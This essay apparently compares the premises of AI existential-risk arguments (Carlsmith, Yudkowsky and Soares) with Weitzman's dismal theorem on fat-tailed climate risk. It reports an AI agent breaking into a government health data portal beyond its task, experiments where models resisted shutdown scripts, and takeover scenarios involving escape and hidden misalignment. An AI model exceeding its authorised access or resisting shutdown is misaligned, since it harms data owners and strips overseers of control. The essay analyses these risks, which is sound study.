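# Which Premises Turn AI Danger into an Existential Risk: Lessons from the Debate over Climate Tail Risk

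## What must be added to "AI is dangerous" to get "AI is an existential risk"?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), who criticizes the idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, counts the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among its prominent supporters. Critics mostly accept that AI can do serious harm, but they doubt that the harm would reach everyone or that it would last. The disagreement is therefore about the premises that lead from "AI is dangerous" to "AI is an existential risk".

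Climate economists had a similar dispute. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about the climate system can make the expected loss from warming unlimited, a result known as the dismal theorem. Critics, including the Yale economist William Nordhaus in a draft titled *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), traced the result to a few assumptions. Both sides agreed that warming was a hazard but disagreed about what made it an extreme one.

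### Existential and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the usual definition of an existential risk: one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for a good future. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For humans, then, an existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of future potential. A global catastrophe, by contrast, is very great worldwide harm from which humanity can still recover.

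The number of deaths does not determine whether a disaster is existential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Two disasters with similar losses could also lead to very different futures if only one left survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. People could even stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real say over where civilisation goes. The Sienickis call this permanent disempowerment and count it as existential, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. They also ask for separate evidence of permanence, because a society's failure to recover by some date shows only that the disruption was long.

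Their bookkeeping for the probabilities is simple:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints, given that a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. The last term covers slow routes to those endpoints that involve no acute disaster. To use invented numbers, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent and Q is 95 percent, the first product is 0.5 percent. If Q is instead 50 percent, the product is 5 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still differ tenfold on the existential risk because they disagree about recovery.

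The definition leaves some room for dispute. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge an event by what humanity actually loses or by what it could expect to lose at the time. Suppose a worldwide tyranny seems 90 percent certain to last forever but falls after a century. It was a global catastrophe if we judge by the outcome, since humanity recovered, but an existential one if we judge by expectations when it began, since humanity could then expect to lose most of its future. An AI takeover with a slim chance of reversal would raise the same question.

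### A serious incident that was not existential

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human approval.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament by a minister. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had set it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. This let it list files, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and write a small test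 file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login details, deleted data, or kept a way back in.

People were slow to notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after going back through billions of agent runs. The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, and the agency's staff didn't read the email for about a day and a half. They moved faster after that, and by the time they confirmed the flaw on 15 September, repairs were already under way.

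Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" and also "minor in terms of direct implications", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The breach is good evidence that AI is dangerous, because an agent crossed a boundary that its task did not authorize it to cross. At least three further conditions would have to hold for an event of this kind to be existential.

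The agent would have to be able to hide, spread or resist correction so well that people keep failing to stop it. The June run ended long before anybody knew about it, and ordinary security staff could deal with the vulnerability it had used. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts an AI system that a laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, and can shut down, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers and may be very hard to eradicate. The slow detection in the Medicare case is relevant here because, with a much more capable agent, eight weeks would be a long time to pass before anyone recorded the incident.

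For a catastrophe to last, an AI's aims would also have to survive retraining, unfamiliar situations, copying, and replacement by later models, or the trouble might end with the next version. Carlsmith compares the problem with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the clean-up, as a capable system with lasting aims would. As far as the published documents show, the agent broke in because its task called for data, and nothing in them points to a goal that outlived the run.

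The harm would also have to be irreversible. The Medicare breach was irreversible in one small respect, because information can't be made secret again once someone has copied and read it. But many permanent harms don't affect humanity's future. A permanent harm is existential only when what is lost is large enough, such as the species itself or its ability to govern its own affairs.

An obvious reply is that people can switch off a misbehaving system. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) assesses how much evidence there is against this reply, including an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen AI models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.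 An instruction to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance.

Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. But the existential argument requires that systems resist shutdown when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and the experiment involved no significant harm of any kind. This is a reasonable limit on the result, though it leaves open how systems that are much more capable would behave when more was at stake.

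### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The systems he described were then hypothetical, but both critics and supporters still work from his list of premises. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And the models of the world behind those plans represent, fairly accurately, what gaining power over people would bring about. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument is that by 2070:

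1. Building APS systems will be possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, because of problems with their objectives.
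5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each of the six premises assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies these estimates to get the probability that all six are true. He first put that probability at about 5 percent, then in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

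Premises 1 to 3 describe a situation in which no harm has yet occurred. Premise 4 adds harm, which Carlsmith roughly quantifies as more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, or about one percent of that year's world output. If the argument ended there, its conclusion would be a very expensive disaster, perhaps a global catastrophe. Governments would have strong reason to prevent it, but the first four premises don't rule out recovery.

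Carlsmith's argument becomes existential in its last two premises, 5 and 6. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) includes a table matching his premises to its own claims, and it lists only these two under "existential consequences". Premise 5 is a factual claim that nearly everyone loses power and never regains it. Premise 6 is a value judgement, so a person could accept all the earlier premises and still reject it. Thorstad mentions some ways to do so. For example, one could hold that adding people with good lives does not make the world better, so a future without humans would be no great loss. One could also hold that humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than humans. Carlsmith's concern is with AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

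The largest step is from premise 4 to premise 5, and Carlsmith acknowledges the obstacles. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to large human organisations, which will have good technology, including AI that does as they ask. The system needs computing power, money and some control over physical infrastructure, all of which people guard. Other misaligned systems may also compete with it.

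Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that early incidents would be enough to get the problem fixed, since people can recognise a problem without solving it. More capable systems are better at predicting what humans will catch, so the incidents may stop while the problem remains. Some developers will also continue anyway, because they think the risk is low or the benefits are worth it. Carlsmith himself makes the comparison with climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, governments took up the issue at high level in the late 1960s, scientists began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and in 2021 the problem was still getting worse.

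Thorstad identifies the same gap by looking at motive. Many agents may pursue some power because it is useful for many goals, but it does not follow that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for most human purposes too, yet few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because people also care about other things. Misalignment also comes in degrees. An AI system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but no one would worry about it. So evidence that misalignment is common supports the early premises far more than it supports premise 5.

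The distinction is sound, and anyone arguing for premise 5 has to address it. Thorstad's evidence that capable models would reject harmful ways of pursuing a goal is weaker. Part of it is an exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to consider giving everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to what an agent does in the middle of a task. For example, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal could presumably have explained why it should not break into government servers.

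### The four subclaims of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much starker case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In August 2026 a group of safety researchers used it to stress-test a method for checking whether decision makers understand the safety arguments in front of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, offer one interpretation of the book's central claim as four subclaims, all of which have to be true:

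- *Reachable.* Current techniques lead to superintelligence, because capability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier stands in the way.
- *Unaligned.* Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces. The resulting systems seek power, and nothing protects human survival by default, so an AI that was merely indifferent to people would be lethal.
- *Overpowers.* A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and escapes containment.
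- *Irreversible.* Nobody gets a second try after extinction, and the misalignment stays hidden until control is already gone.

This version needs no separate argument for permanence, since extinction is irreversible by definition. It does have to show that an AI able to overpower humanity would go on to kill everyone, and that claim rests largely on the idea that indifference to humans would be enough to lead it to do so. Carlsmith's argument does not require anybody to die, but it has to show that billions of living people would never regain power. The second half of the *Irreversible* subclaim, about hidden misalignment, matters to both versions because hidden misalignment would keep people from correcting course while they still could.

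Barrett and colleagues suspect that it would be hard to dismiss every significant objection to the four-part case. They also note that its framing leaves out catastrophes involving weaker AI systems, which could happen through human malice or the erosion of institutions, for example.

The table sets the two versions side by side and gives the strongest conclusion available if the argument stops at each stage.

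| Stage | Carlsmith | Barrett and colleagues | Conclusion if the argument stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems appear | Premises 1 and 2 | *Reachable* | No harm yet |
| Their aims are wrong | Premise 3 | *Unaligned* | A hazard |
| They act on those aims, with large effects | Premise 4 | Part of *Unaligned* (power-seeking) | Serious harm, possibly a global catastrophe |
| Humans lose the contest | Premise 5, "disempowering" | *Overpowers* | Loss of control, perhaps temporary |
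| There is no way back | Premise 5, "permanently" | *Irreversible* | Permanent loss of control, or extinction |
| The loss destroys humanity's potential | Premise 6 | No separate subclaim | Existential catastrophe |

Goal stability is the easiest of the three additions to overlook, because neither version of the argument states it as a separate premise. Premise 3 and the *Unaligned* subclaim concern an AI system's goals when people deploy it. But both arguments' conclusion that the outcome would be permanent also depends on those goals surviving retraining and carrying over to successor systems years later. An AI regime whose goals drifted might turn hostile, or it might hand power back.

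### Tails, expected utility and the climate comparison

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, such as every size of loss. Its tails are the far ends, where outcomes are extreme and rare. As outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls exponentially or faster in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat one. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x), a thin tail. A loss above 20 is then about 22,000 times rarer than a loss above 10. If the chance is instead 1/x², a fat tail, a loss above 20 is only four times rarer than one above 10, and a loss above 40 is four times rarer again. Nordhaus mentions a scheme that adds a class of medium tails between the two, while Weitzman works with thin and fat.

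Economists' standard measure for choices under risk is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Value here means welfare, not money. A lost dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so losses that bring people close to ruin weigh more than their dollar amount suggests. If outcomes get worse faster than they get rarer, the rarest ones can dominate the sum, but if they get worse more slowly, an analyst can safely ignore the far extremes.

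Nordhaus explains the point with building codes. A city might plan only for earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and so ban building within 100 metres of a fault. Its planners then repeat the analysis for rarer quakes, with cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. Often the best distance barely changes, because the bigger quakes do more damage but not enough to change the plan. Sometimes it changes a good deal before settling, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and there is no best policy. The dismal theorem is a case of strong tail dominance.

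Both economists mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed perhaps half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" that might compare with catastrophic climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and "runaway computer systems". He allowed that each might deserve its own analysis along the lines of the dismal theorem. He admitted that he had little more than "raw intuition" for ranking climate change above the rest. He gave reasons for only two of the others, citing grounds for reassurance that he did not find for climate change. Natural selection has already tried endless combinations of genes, which is some reason to expect that escaped genetically modified crops would not overrun wild species. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to conclude that the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact is tiny.

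Weitzman did not apply the same test to computers. Under that test, advanced AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is no record of earlier superintelligences to count and no agreed principle that would dampen the danger. But a lack of reassurance does not show that the probability is high. For climate, Weitzman could draw rough tail estimates from 22 published studies, and there is nothing comparable for AI.

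Nordhaus's remark is even briefer. He had found no case of strong tail dominance in climate change, but he closed by naming other possibilities that still justified attention to extreme events, both mundane (earthquakes and financial meltdowns) and exotic (asteroids and "robotic enslavement"). Neither he nor Weitzman analysed how an AI catastrophe might happen, how likely it was, or whether anyone could recover from it.

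## How did Weitzman derive an unlimited loss from climate uncertainty?

Weitzman's argument starts from climate sensitivity, the amount by which the Earth's average surface temperature eventually rises if carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said it was probably between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The panel added that it could not exclude values well above 4.5°C, and Weitzman built his case on that remark.

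Weitzman first made rough estimates of how likely extreme warming is. He then proved a theorem about expected utility when nobody knows the spread of possible outcomes. The theorem would hold even if his climate estimates were wrong, but he needed them to argue that it matters for climate change.

### How feedback produces a long tail

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warming sets off further changes. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Let the feedback gain f be the share of any warming that comes back as additional warming. The first 1.2°C then produces another 1.2 × f, which produces another 1.2 × f², and so on. If f is below one, the series adds up to

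S = 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2/(1 − f)

where S is the climate sensitivity in degrees. With f = 0.5, the steps are 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and so on, and the total is 2.4°C. At f = 1 each round of warming would be as large as the last and the process would run away. The same arithmetic applies to anything that amplifies itself, including AI research that speeds up AI research.

Roe and Baker's *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) used this formula to work out how uncertainty about f affects uncertainty about warming. They assumed a bell curve for f with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which is typical of climate models. The table converts equal steps in f into degrees of warming.

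| Feedback gain f | Position on the bell curve | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Two standard deviations below the mean | 2.0°C |
| 0.52 | One below | 2.5°C |
| 0.65 | Mean | 3.4°C |
| 0.78 | One above | 5.5°C |
| 0.91 | Two above | 13.3°C |

If f is two steps lower than estimated, warming is about 1.5°C lower than expected, but if f is two steps higher, warming is about 10°C higher. The asymmetry comes entirely from dividing by 1 − f, which approaches zero as f approaches one.

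This tail is fat in the strict sense, even though the bell curve for f is thin-tailed. For S to exceed a large value x without running away, f must fall between 1 − 1.2/x and 1. That window is 1.2/x wide, so if f has any probability density near 1, the chance of exceeding x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, which means that doubling the warming level x only halves the chance of exceeding it.

In one set of climate models that Roe and Baker used, clouds contributed only 0.17 of a total feedback of 0.70, but they were the largest source of disagreement between the models. Better data would make the most extreme sensitivities much less likely, but would do little to rule out values just above the IPCC's range. If researchers halved the standard deviation of f from 0.20 to 0.10 and the mean stayed at 0.65, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C would remain 18 percent, while the chance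 of more than 8°C, counting runaway cases, would drop from 16 percent to 2 percent.

Other scientists disputed how much one could conclude from the tail. *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, noted that evidence from past climates can shrink the tail. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) found no such tail in models with genuinely nonlinear feedbacks.

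### Where the 5 percent and 1 percent came from

Weitzman based his own numbers on the 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited, treating them as equally credible. Each study implied a 5 percent chance that warming would exceed a certain level, and those levels had an average of 7°C and a median of 6.4°C. From the general shape of the studies' probability curves, he judged that there was about a 1 percent chance of a sensitivity above 10°C.

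These figures leave out the carbon that warming releases from thawing permafrost and other soils. Margaret Torn and John Harte had estimated from 420,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records that such releases add about 0.067 to the feedback gain, f. This addition has a small effect near the middle of the range and a much larger one at high sensitivities. It raises a sensitivity of 3°C (f = 0.60) to 3.6°C (f = 0.667), one of 7°C (f = 0.829) to 11.5°C (f = 0.896), and one of 10°C (f = 0.88) to 22.6°C (f = 0.947).

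Weitzman rounded these results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He assumed that actual warming over the next two centuries or so would have roughly the same odds. His reason was that greenhouse gases were on course to double by the middle of this century and would probably stay above that level for at least another hundred years. The Earth was last about 10°C hotter than it is now in the Eocene epoch, roughly 55 to 34 million years ago.

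Weitzman called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They are particularly sensitive to the carbon correction, because it acts where the formula is steepest. If Torn and Harte had found 0.03 instead of 0.067, the 22.6°C figure would have been 13.3°C. Weitzman replied that his point would survive a considerably smaller correction, and that nobody had a clearly better way to estimate such extremes. The first claim is fair if his point is only that the tail is long, but it's less convincing as a defence of the number 20.

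### What an unknown spread does to a forecast

Feedback can produce a fat tail, but Weitzman expected one for a more general reason, which is that people have too little experience of extreme events to learn how likely they are. His theorem formalizes this in a deliberately simple model with only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away.

Let C be future consumption after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set at 1. Weitzman works with its natural logarithm, Y = ln C. Y is zero when people consume as much as they do today, −4.6 when they consume 1 percent as much, and −6.9 when they consume 0.1 percent as much. In his simplest version, each degree of warming reduces consumption by the same proportion, so Y can fall without limit as temperatures rise.

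Suppose Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean μ and a standard deviation s. If s is also known, the tails are thin and very low consumption is extremely unlikely. But s is a structural parameter, part of the process that generates outcomes. Analysts cannot observe it directly and must estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n scientific studies. In the climate analogy, s corresponds to the amplifier, since a larger s turns the same shock into a larger change.

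To make a forecast, the analyst averages over all the possible values of s. Suppose s is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and disaster means landing more than 5 units below the mean. The chance of disaster is about 1 in 3.5 million if s = 1 and about 0.6 percent if s = 2. The average is about 0.3 percent, nearly all of it from the wider curve. Using the midpoint, s = 1.5, would give a chance about one-seventh as large.

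Averaging over only two values of s still gives a thin tail, so to get a fat one the analyst has to allow for every value of s, however large. Weitzman therefore assumed that the analyst's belief about s, before seeing any data, is proportional to s^(−k). A larger k represents stronger prior knowledge and gives less weight to very wide spreads. He chose this form because an analyst's decisions should not depend on the units of measurement, and only a power of s guarantees that. A belief that ruled out large spreads more firmly could avoid the infinite result, as he acknowledged, but the answer would then depend heavily on the details of that belief.

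Combining this starting belief with the data turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. Its density is proportional to

(1 + (y − μ)²/(nv))^(−(n + k)/2)

where v is the variance measured in the sample. Far from the mean, this falls like |y|^(−(n + k)), which is a power of the distance and therefore a fat tail. The economist John Geweke had pointed out the trouble this causes for expected utility in 2001. The next table compares the chance of an outcome at least so far below the mean, taking k = 1 and measuring distance in standard deviations.

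| Distance below the mean | Spread known | Spread learned from 10 observations | Spread learned from 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 41 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 820,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 2 × 10^16 |

The three columns hardly differ near the middle, where a hundred observations bring the forecast very close to the normal curve, but they differ greatly further out. Even with a hundred observations, an outcome 10 standard deviations below the mean is millions of times more likely than it would be if the spread were known.

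This is also why data about ordinary outcomes are of so little use in estimating the chance of extreme ones. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve to climate sensitivity so that both gave a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is 2 percent under the thin-tailed curve and 6 percent under the fat-tailed one. For at least 10°C, it is less than one in a million under the thin-tailed curve and 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed one, which is about 20,000 times as high.

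### The race between probability and value

A fat tail makes the expected loss unlimited only if the extreme outcomes matter enough, and Weitzman used a standard assumption about utility to determine how much they matter. If relative risk aversion is η and consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) times what it is worth today. With η = 2, which Weitzman took as a plausible value, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 percent.

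The quantity he follows is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one sure extra unit in the future:

E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

E means the expected value, and β is a discount for delay. The expression e^(−ηY) is C^(−η) rewritten in terms of Y. A sure unit is valuable partly because it would remain if everything else were lost, so its price rises with the danger of ruin. Economists call the result infinite because this price has no upper limit. The physical damage is still finite, since people can lose at most everything they have.

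If the spread s is known, the price is finite, because the bell curve falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises. The expectation equals β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). Economists routinely use versions of this formula to price shares, set discount rates and assess climate policy.

When the spread is unknown, the probability density far into the tail falls roughly as 1/x^(n + k), where x is the distance Y has fallen below zero. The value of an extra unit rises as e^(ηx), and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Until x reaches about (n + k)/η, the falling density outweighs the rising value, so each further step into the tail adds less than the one before. Beyond that point each step adds more, and the total grows without limit.

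More data only moves the turning point to a lower level of consumption. With ten observations, k = 1 and η = 2, it comes at x = 5.5, where consumption is about 0.4 percent of today's. With a hundred observations, it comes at x = 50.5, where consumption is about 10^(−22) times today's. Beyond the turning point the exponential still dominates, even with a million observations, because n is finite.

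Discounting does not make the expected loss finite either. The factor β multiplies the expectation by a fixed number, and a fixed fraction of something unlimited is still unlimited. Weitzman concluded that the debate over the right discount rate, which had dominated climate economics, might be secondary to the debate over catastrophe.

Weitzman proved the result for a very broad class of distribution shapes besides the bell curve, including ones that rule out unlimited catastrophe once their width is known. It also holds for other utility functions, provided that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

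### Why the model needs a floor on consumption

People would die long before consumption fell to 10^(−22) of today's level, so Weitzman set a floor, D, below which consumption means death. He admitted that the floor was ad hoc and defended it only as better than the alternatives. Its advantage was that he could tie it to something economists had tried to measure.

That something is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Weitzman's parameter λ expresses the same kind of trade as a multiple of consumption, so a person facing a tiny probability of death q would want extra consumption of about λq as compensation. He inferred from studies of individual risks that λ was around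 100, accurate at best to within a factor of ten. He thought it should presumably be much higher for the end of civilisation or of life on Earth, and used 1,000 as an example.

The floor follows from λ. With η = 2, and with the utility of death set at zero, the utility of consuming C is 1/D − 1/C. At today's level that is 1/D − 1, and a small extra amount of consumption adds utility one for one. A person who is indifferent between the extra consumption λq and avoiding the risk q must therefore have

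λ = 1/D − 1, or D = 1/(1 + λ)

The floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption when λ = 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ = 1,000. If people would pay more to avoid ruin, the calculation has to include more of the tail.

In the theorem's final form, E[M] grows without limit as λ grows, for any fixed amount of prior and observed knowledge. But for any fixed λ, enough data will bring E[M] to its correct finite value, so an analyst who is confident about λ can hope to collect enough evidence to stop worrying about the tail. An analyst who lacks that confidence can't use any finite amount of evidence to rule out that a larger λ would overturn the answer.

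The same utility function gives a price for removing a danger altogether. Suppose there is a probability p of ruin, and people can eliminate it by giving up a share w of their consumption. If they do nothing, their expected utility is (1 − p) × λ, since ruin counts as zero. If they pay, they have 1 − w left for certain, with utility 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). They should be willing to pay until the two are equal:

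1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − p) × λ

1/(1 − w) = 1 + pλ

w = pλ/(1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, p = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, so pλ is 5. Then w, the share of consumption one would give up to remove this half-percent chance of ruin, is 5/6, or 83 percent. If λ is 100 instead, pλ is 0.5 and w falls to 33 percent.

Only the product pλ matters in this formula, so a tenfold mistake about how bad ruin is changes the result as much as a tenfold mistake about how likely it is. If p were 0.0005, the 83 percent would become 33 percent even with λ = 1,000. A small but ordinary probability and a large but finite stake are enough to produce an alarming number here, without the infinite limit.

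In 2011 Weitzman tried a cruder calculation with American figures. A statistical life was worth about $10 million and average income was about $50,000, so a life was worth 200 years of income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed curve gave about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming. He treated that much warming as the death of humanity and multiplied 200 years by 1 in 20, which gave a willingness to pay of ten years' income per person. He said the example had serious flaws. It takes a price that people put on very small risks, for example, and applies it to a large one. He offered it to show how hard it is to find any upper limit that isn't enormous.

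### What Weitzman did and did not claim

With fat tails and steep enough damage, the willingness to pay in Weitzman's model approaches 100 percent of consumption as λ grows. He wrote that this "does not mean, of course, that we should be spending 100% of consumption" on cutting emissions. He also said that he did not know how much extra caution his result justified, and that the remedies might have fat tails of their own, since buried carbon dioxide, for example, might escape.

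Weitzman put the burden of proof on any economist who calculates the costs and benefits of climate policy without considering that structural uncertainty might matter more than discounting or ordinary risk. He thought such an economist should be able to explain why the bad tail makes no significant difference. In a less technical version, *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), he wrote slightly more cautiously that the burden "might be" on them.

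Meeting this requirement would have meant changing most models of the time, which treated central forecasts as certain and then varied a few parameters. The few that included uncertainty generally used thin tails or cut the distribution off at a convenient point. If the floor is at 1 percent of today's consumption, modellers have to consider losses of up to 99 percent before they can ignore anything larger. Running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs does not solve this on its own, because nearly all the runs will miss the rare cases that dominate the average. Weitzman wanted modellers to sample the worst scenarios far more often than their probability warrants, and then correct for the oversampling.

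Weitzman soon defended the argument, first in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). By 2011 he was calling infinity "a side show". Economists can easily remove it by capping the losses or trimming the probabilities, but the answer then depends on where they set the limit. He now described the main problem as a lack of robustness, meaning that seemingly minor modelling choices could reverse the policy advice.

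He also argued that policymakers who are unsure whether the tail is fat or thin should not be neutral between the two. Suppose someone thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be correct. The average of the two distributions still has a fat tail, half as high, so expected losses stay closer to those of the fat-tailed model. This follows from the mathematics of expected utility, but it gives great influence to whoever proposes the most frightening model that others can't rule out. Policymakers therefore need some test for which frightening models deserve attention.

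### How much does anyone know about the tail?

Weitzman assessed a particular danger by how much prior knowledge and observed evidence restrain its tail. These are k and n in his theorem, and the larger their sum, the faster the tail falls. One of his two comparisons with climate change illustrates the role of prior knowledge, and the other illustrates the role of observed evidence.

The reason to doubt that genetically modified crops are dangerous comes mainly from prior knowledge, since the argument from natural selection applies before anyone collects data. Weitzman added that the traits farmers want are not the ones that help plants compete in the wild, that "superweeds" had so far been a minor problem, and that breeders can insert genes that stop a modified plant from reproducing.

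Reassurance about asteroids comes mostly from observations of orbits and past collisions. Weitzman considered an impact so large that it happens about once in a hundred million years, or a chance of about 2 in a million over two centuries. He wrote that the 1 percent chance he gave to more than 20°C of warming was roughly 10,000 times larger. By his own figures it is about 5,000 times larger, though the difference hardly affects the comparison.

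Weitzman found little of either kind of knowledge about climate change. He pointed to air bubbles in Antarctic ice, which record carbon dioxide levels for the past 800,000 years. Over that period the level stayed between 180 and 300 parts per million and never rose by more than 30 parts per million in a thousand years. By 2009 it was at 385 and had risen by 30 in the previous 17 years. The ice record is excellent, but it adds little to n because it contains nothing comparable to what people are now doing.

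Weitzman accepted that climate change gives people more time to learn and change course than an accident in biotechnology would. But that time is useful only if a late correction works. He cited estimates that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 a century later and about 500 after a thousand years.

The test is sensible, but the ranking doesn't follow from the theorem alone. Without a floor on consumption, the expected loss is unlimited for any finite amount of knowledge, so asteroids would rank as badly as the climate. Knowledge makes a difference only once someone has decided how large λ is, because what matters then is whether the tail becomes negligible before consumption reaches the floor. Two people with the same evidence could disagree about that. Weitzman left the decision to a case-by-case "rule of reason".

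## Which assumptions carried the climate result?

Critics of the dismal theorem rarely disputed its mathematics, but they did dispute Weitzman's assumptions about how much consumption is worth to people who have almost none, how quickly outcomes become less likely as they become more extreme, and what climate policy can achieve. Millner (2013) reviewed these objections in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* and concluded that those about the value of consumption succeed, while the others work only against Weitzman's original model and fail once economists extend it.

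### What is consumption worth near zero?

In the utility function Weitzman used, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus objected that a society with these preferences would pay almost anything to remove a negligible risk. If it could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, it would spend the money whether the chance of impact was one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

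Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, isolated the effect of this assumption with a simple model. Warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of today's level, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it. With relative risk aversion η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is then worth (1 + T)² times what it is worth today. Pindyck compared two probability distributions for warming by the end of the century. The chance of exceeding T is e^(−T/2) under a thin-tailed exponential distribution and (1 + T)^(−4/3) under a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. They give almost the same chance of 4.5°C or more (10.5 and 10.3 percent) but very different chances of 10°C or more (0.7 and 4.1 percent).

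The expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the exponential distribution and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then assumed that the value stops rising at some temperature. The table applies his formulas to several such caps.

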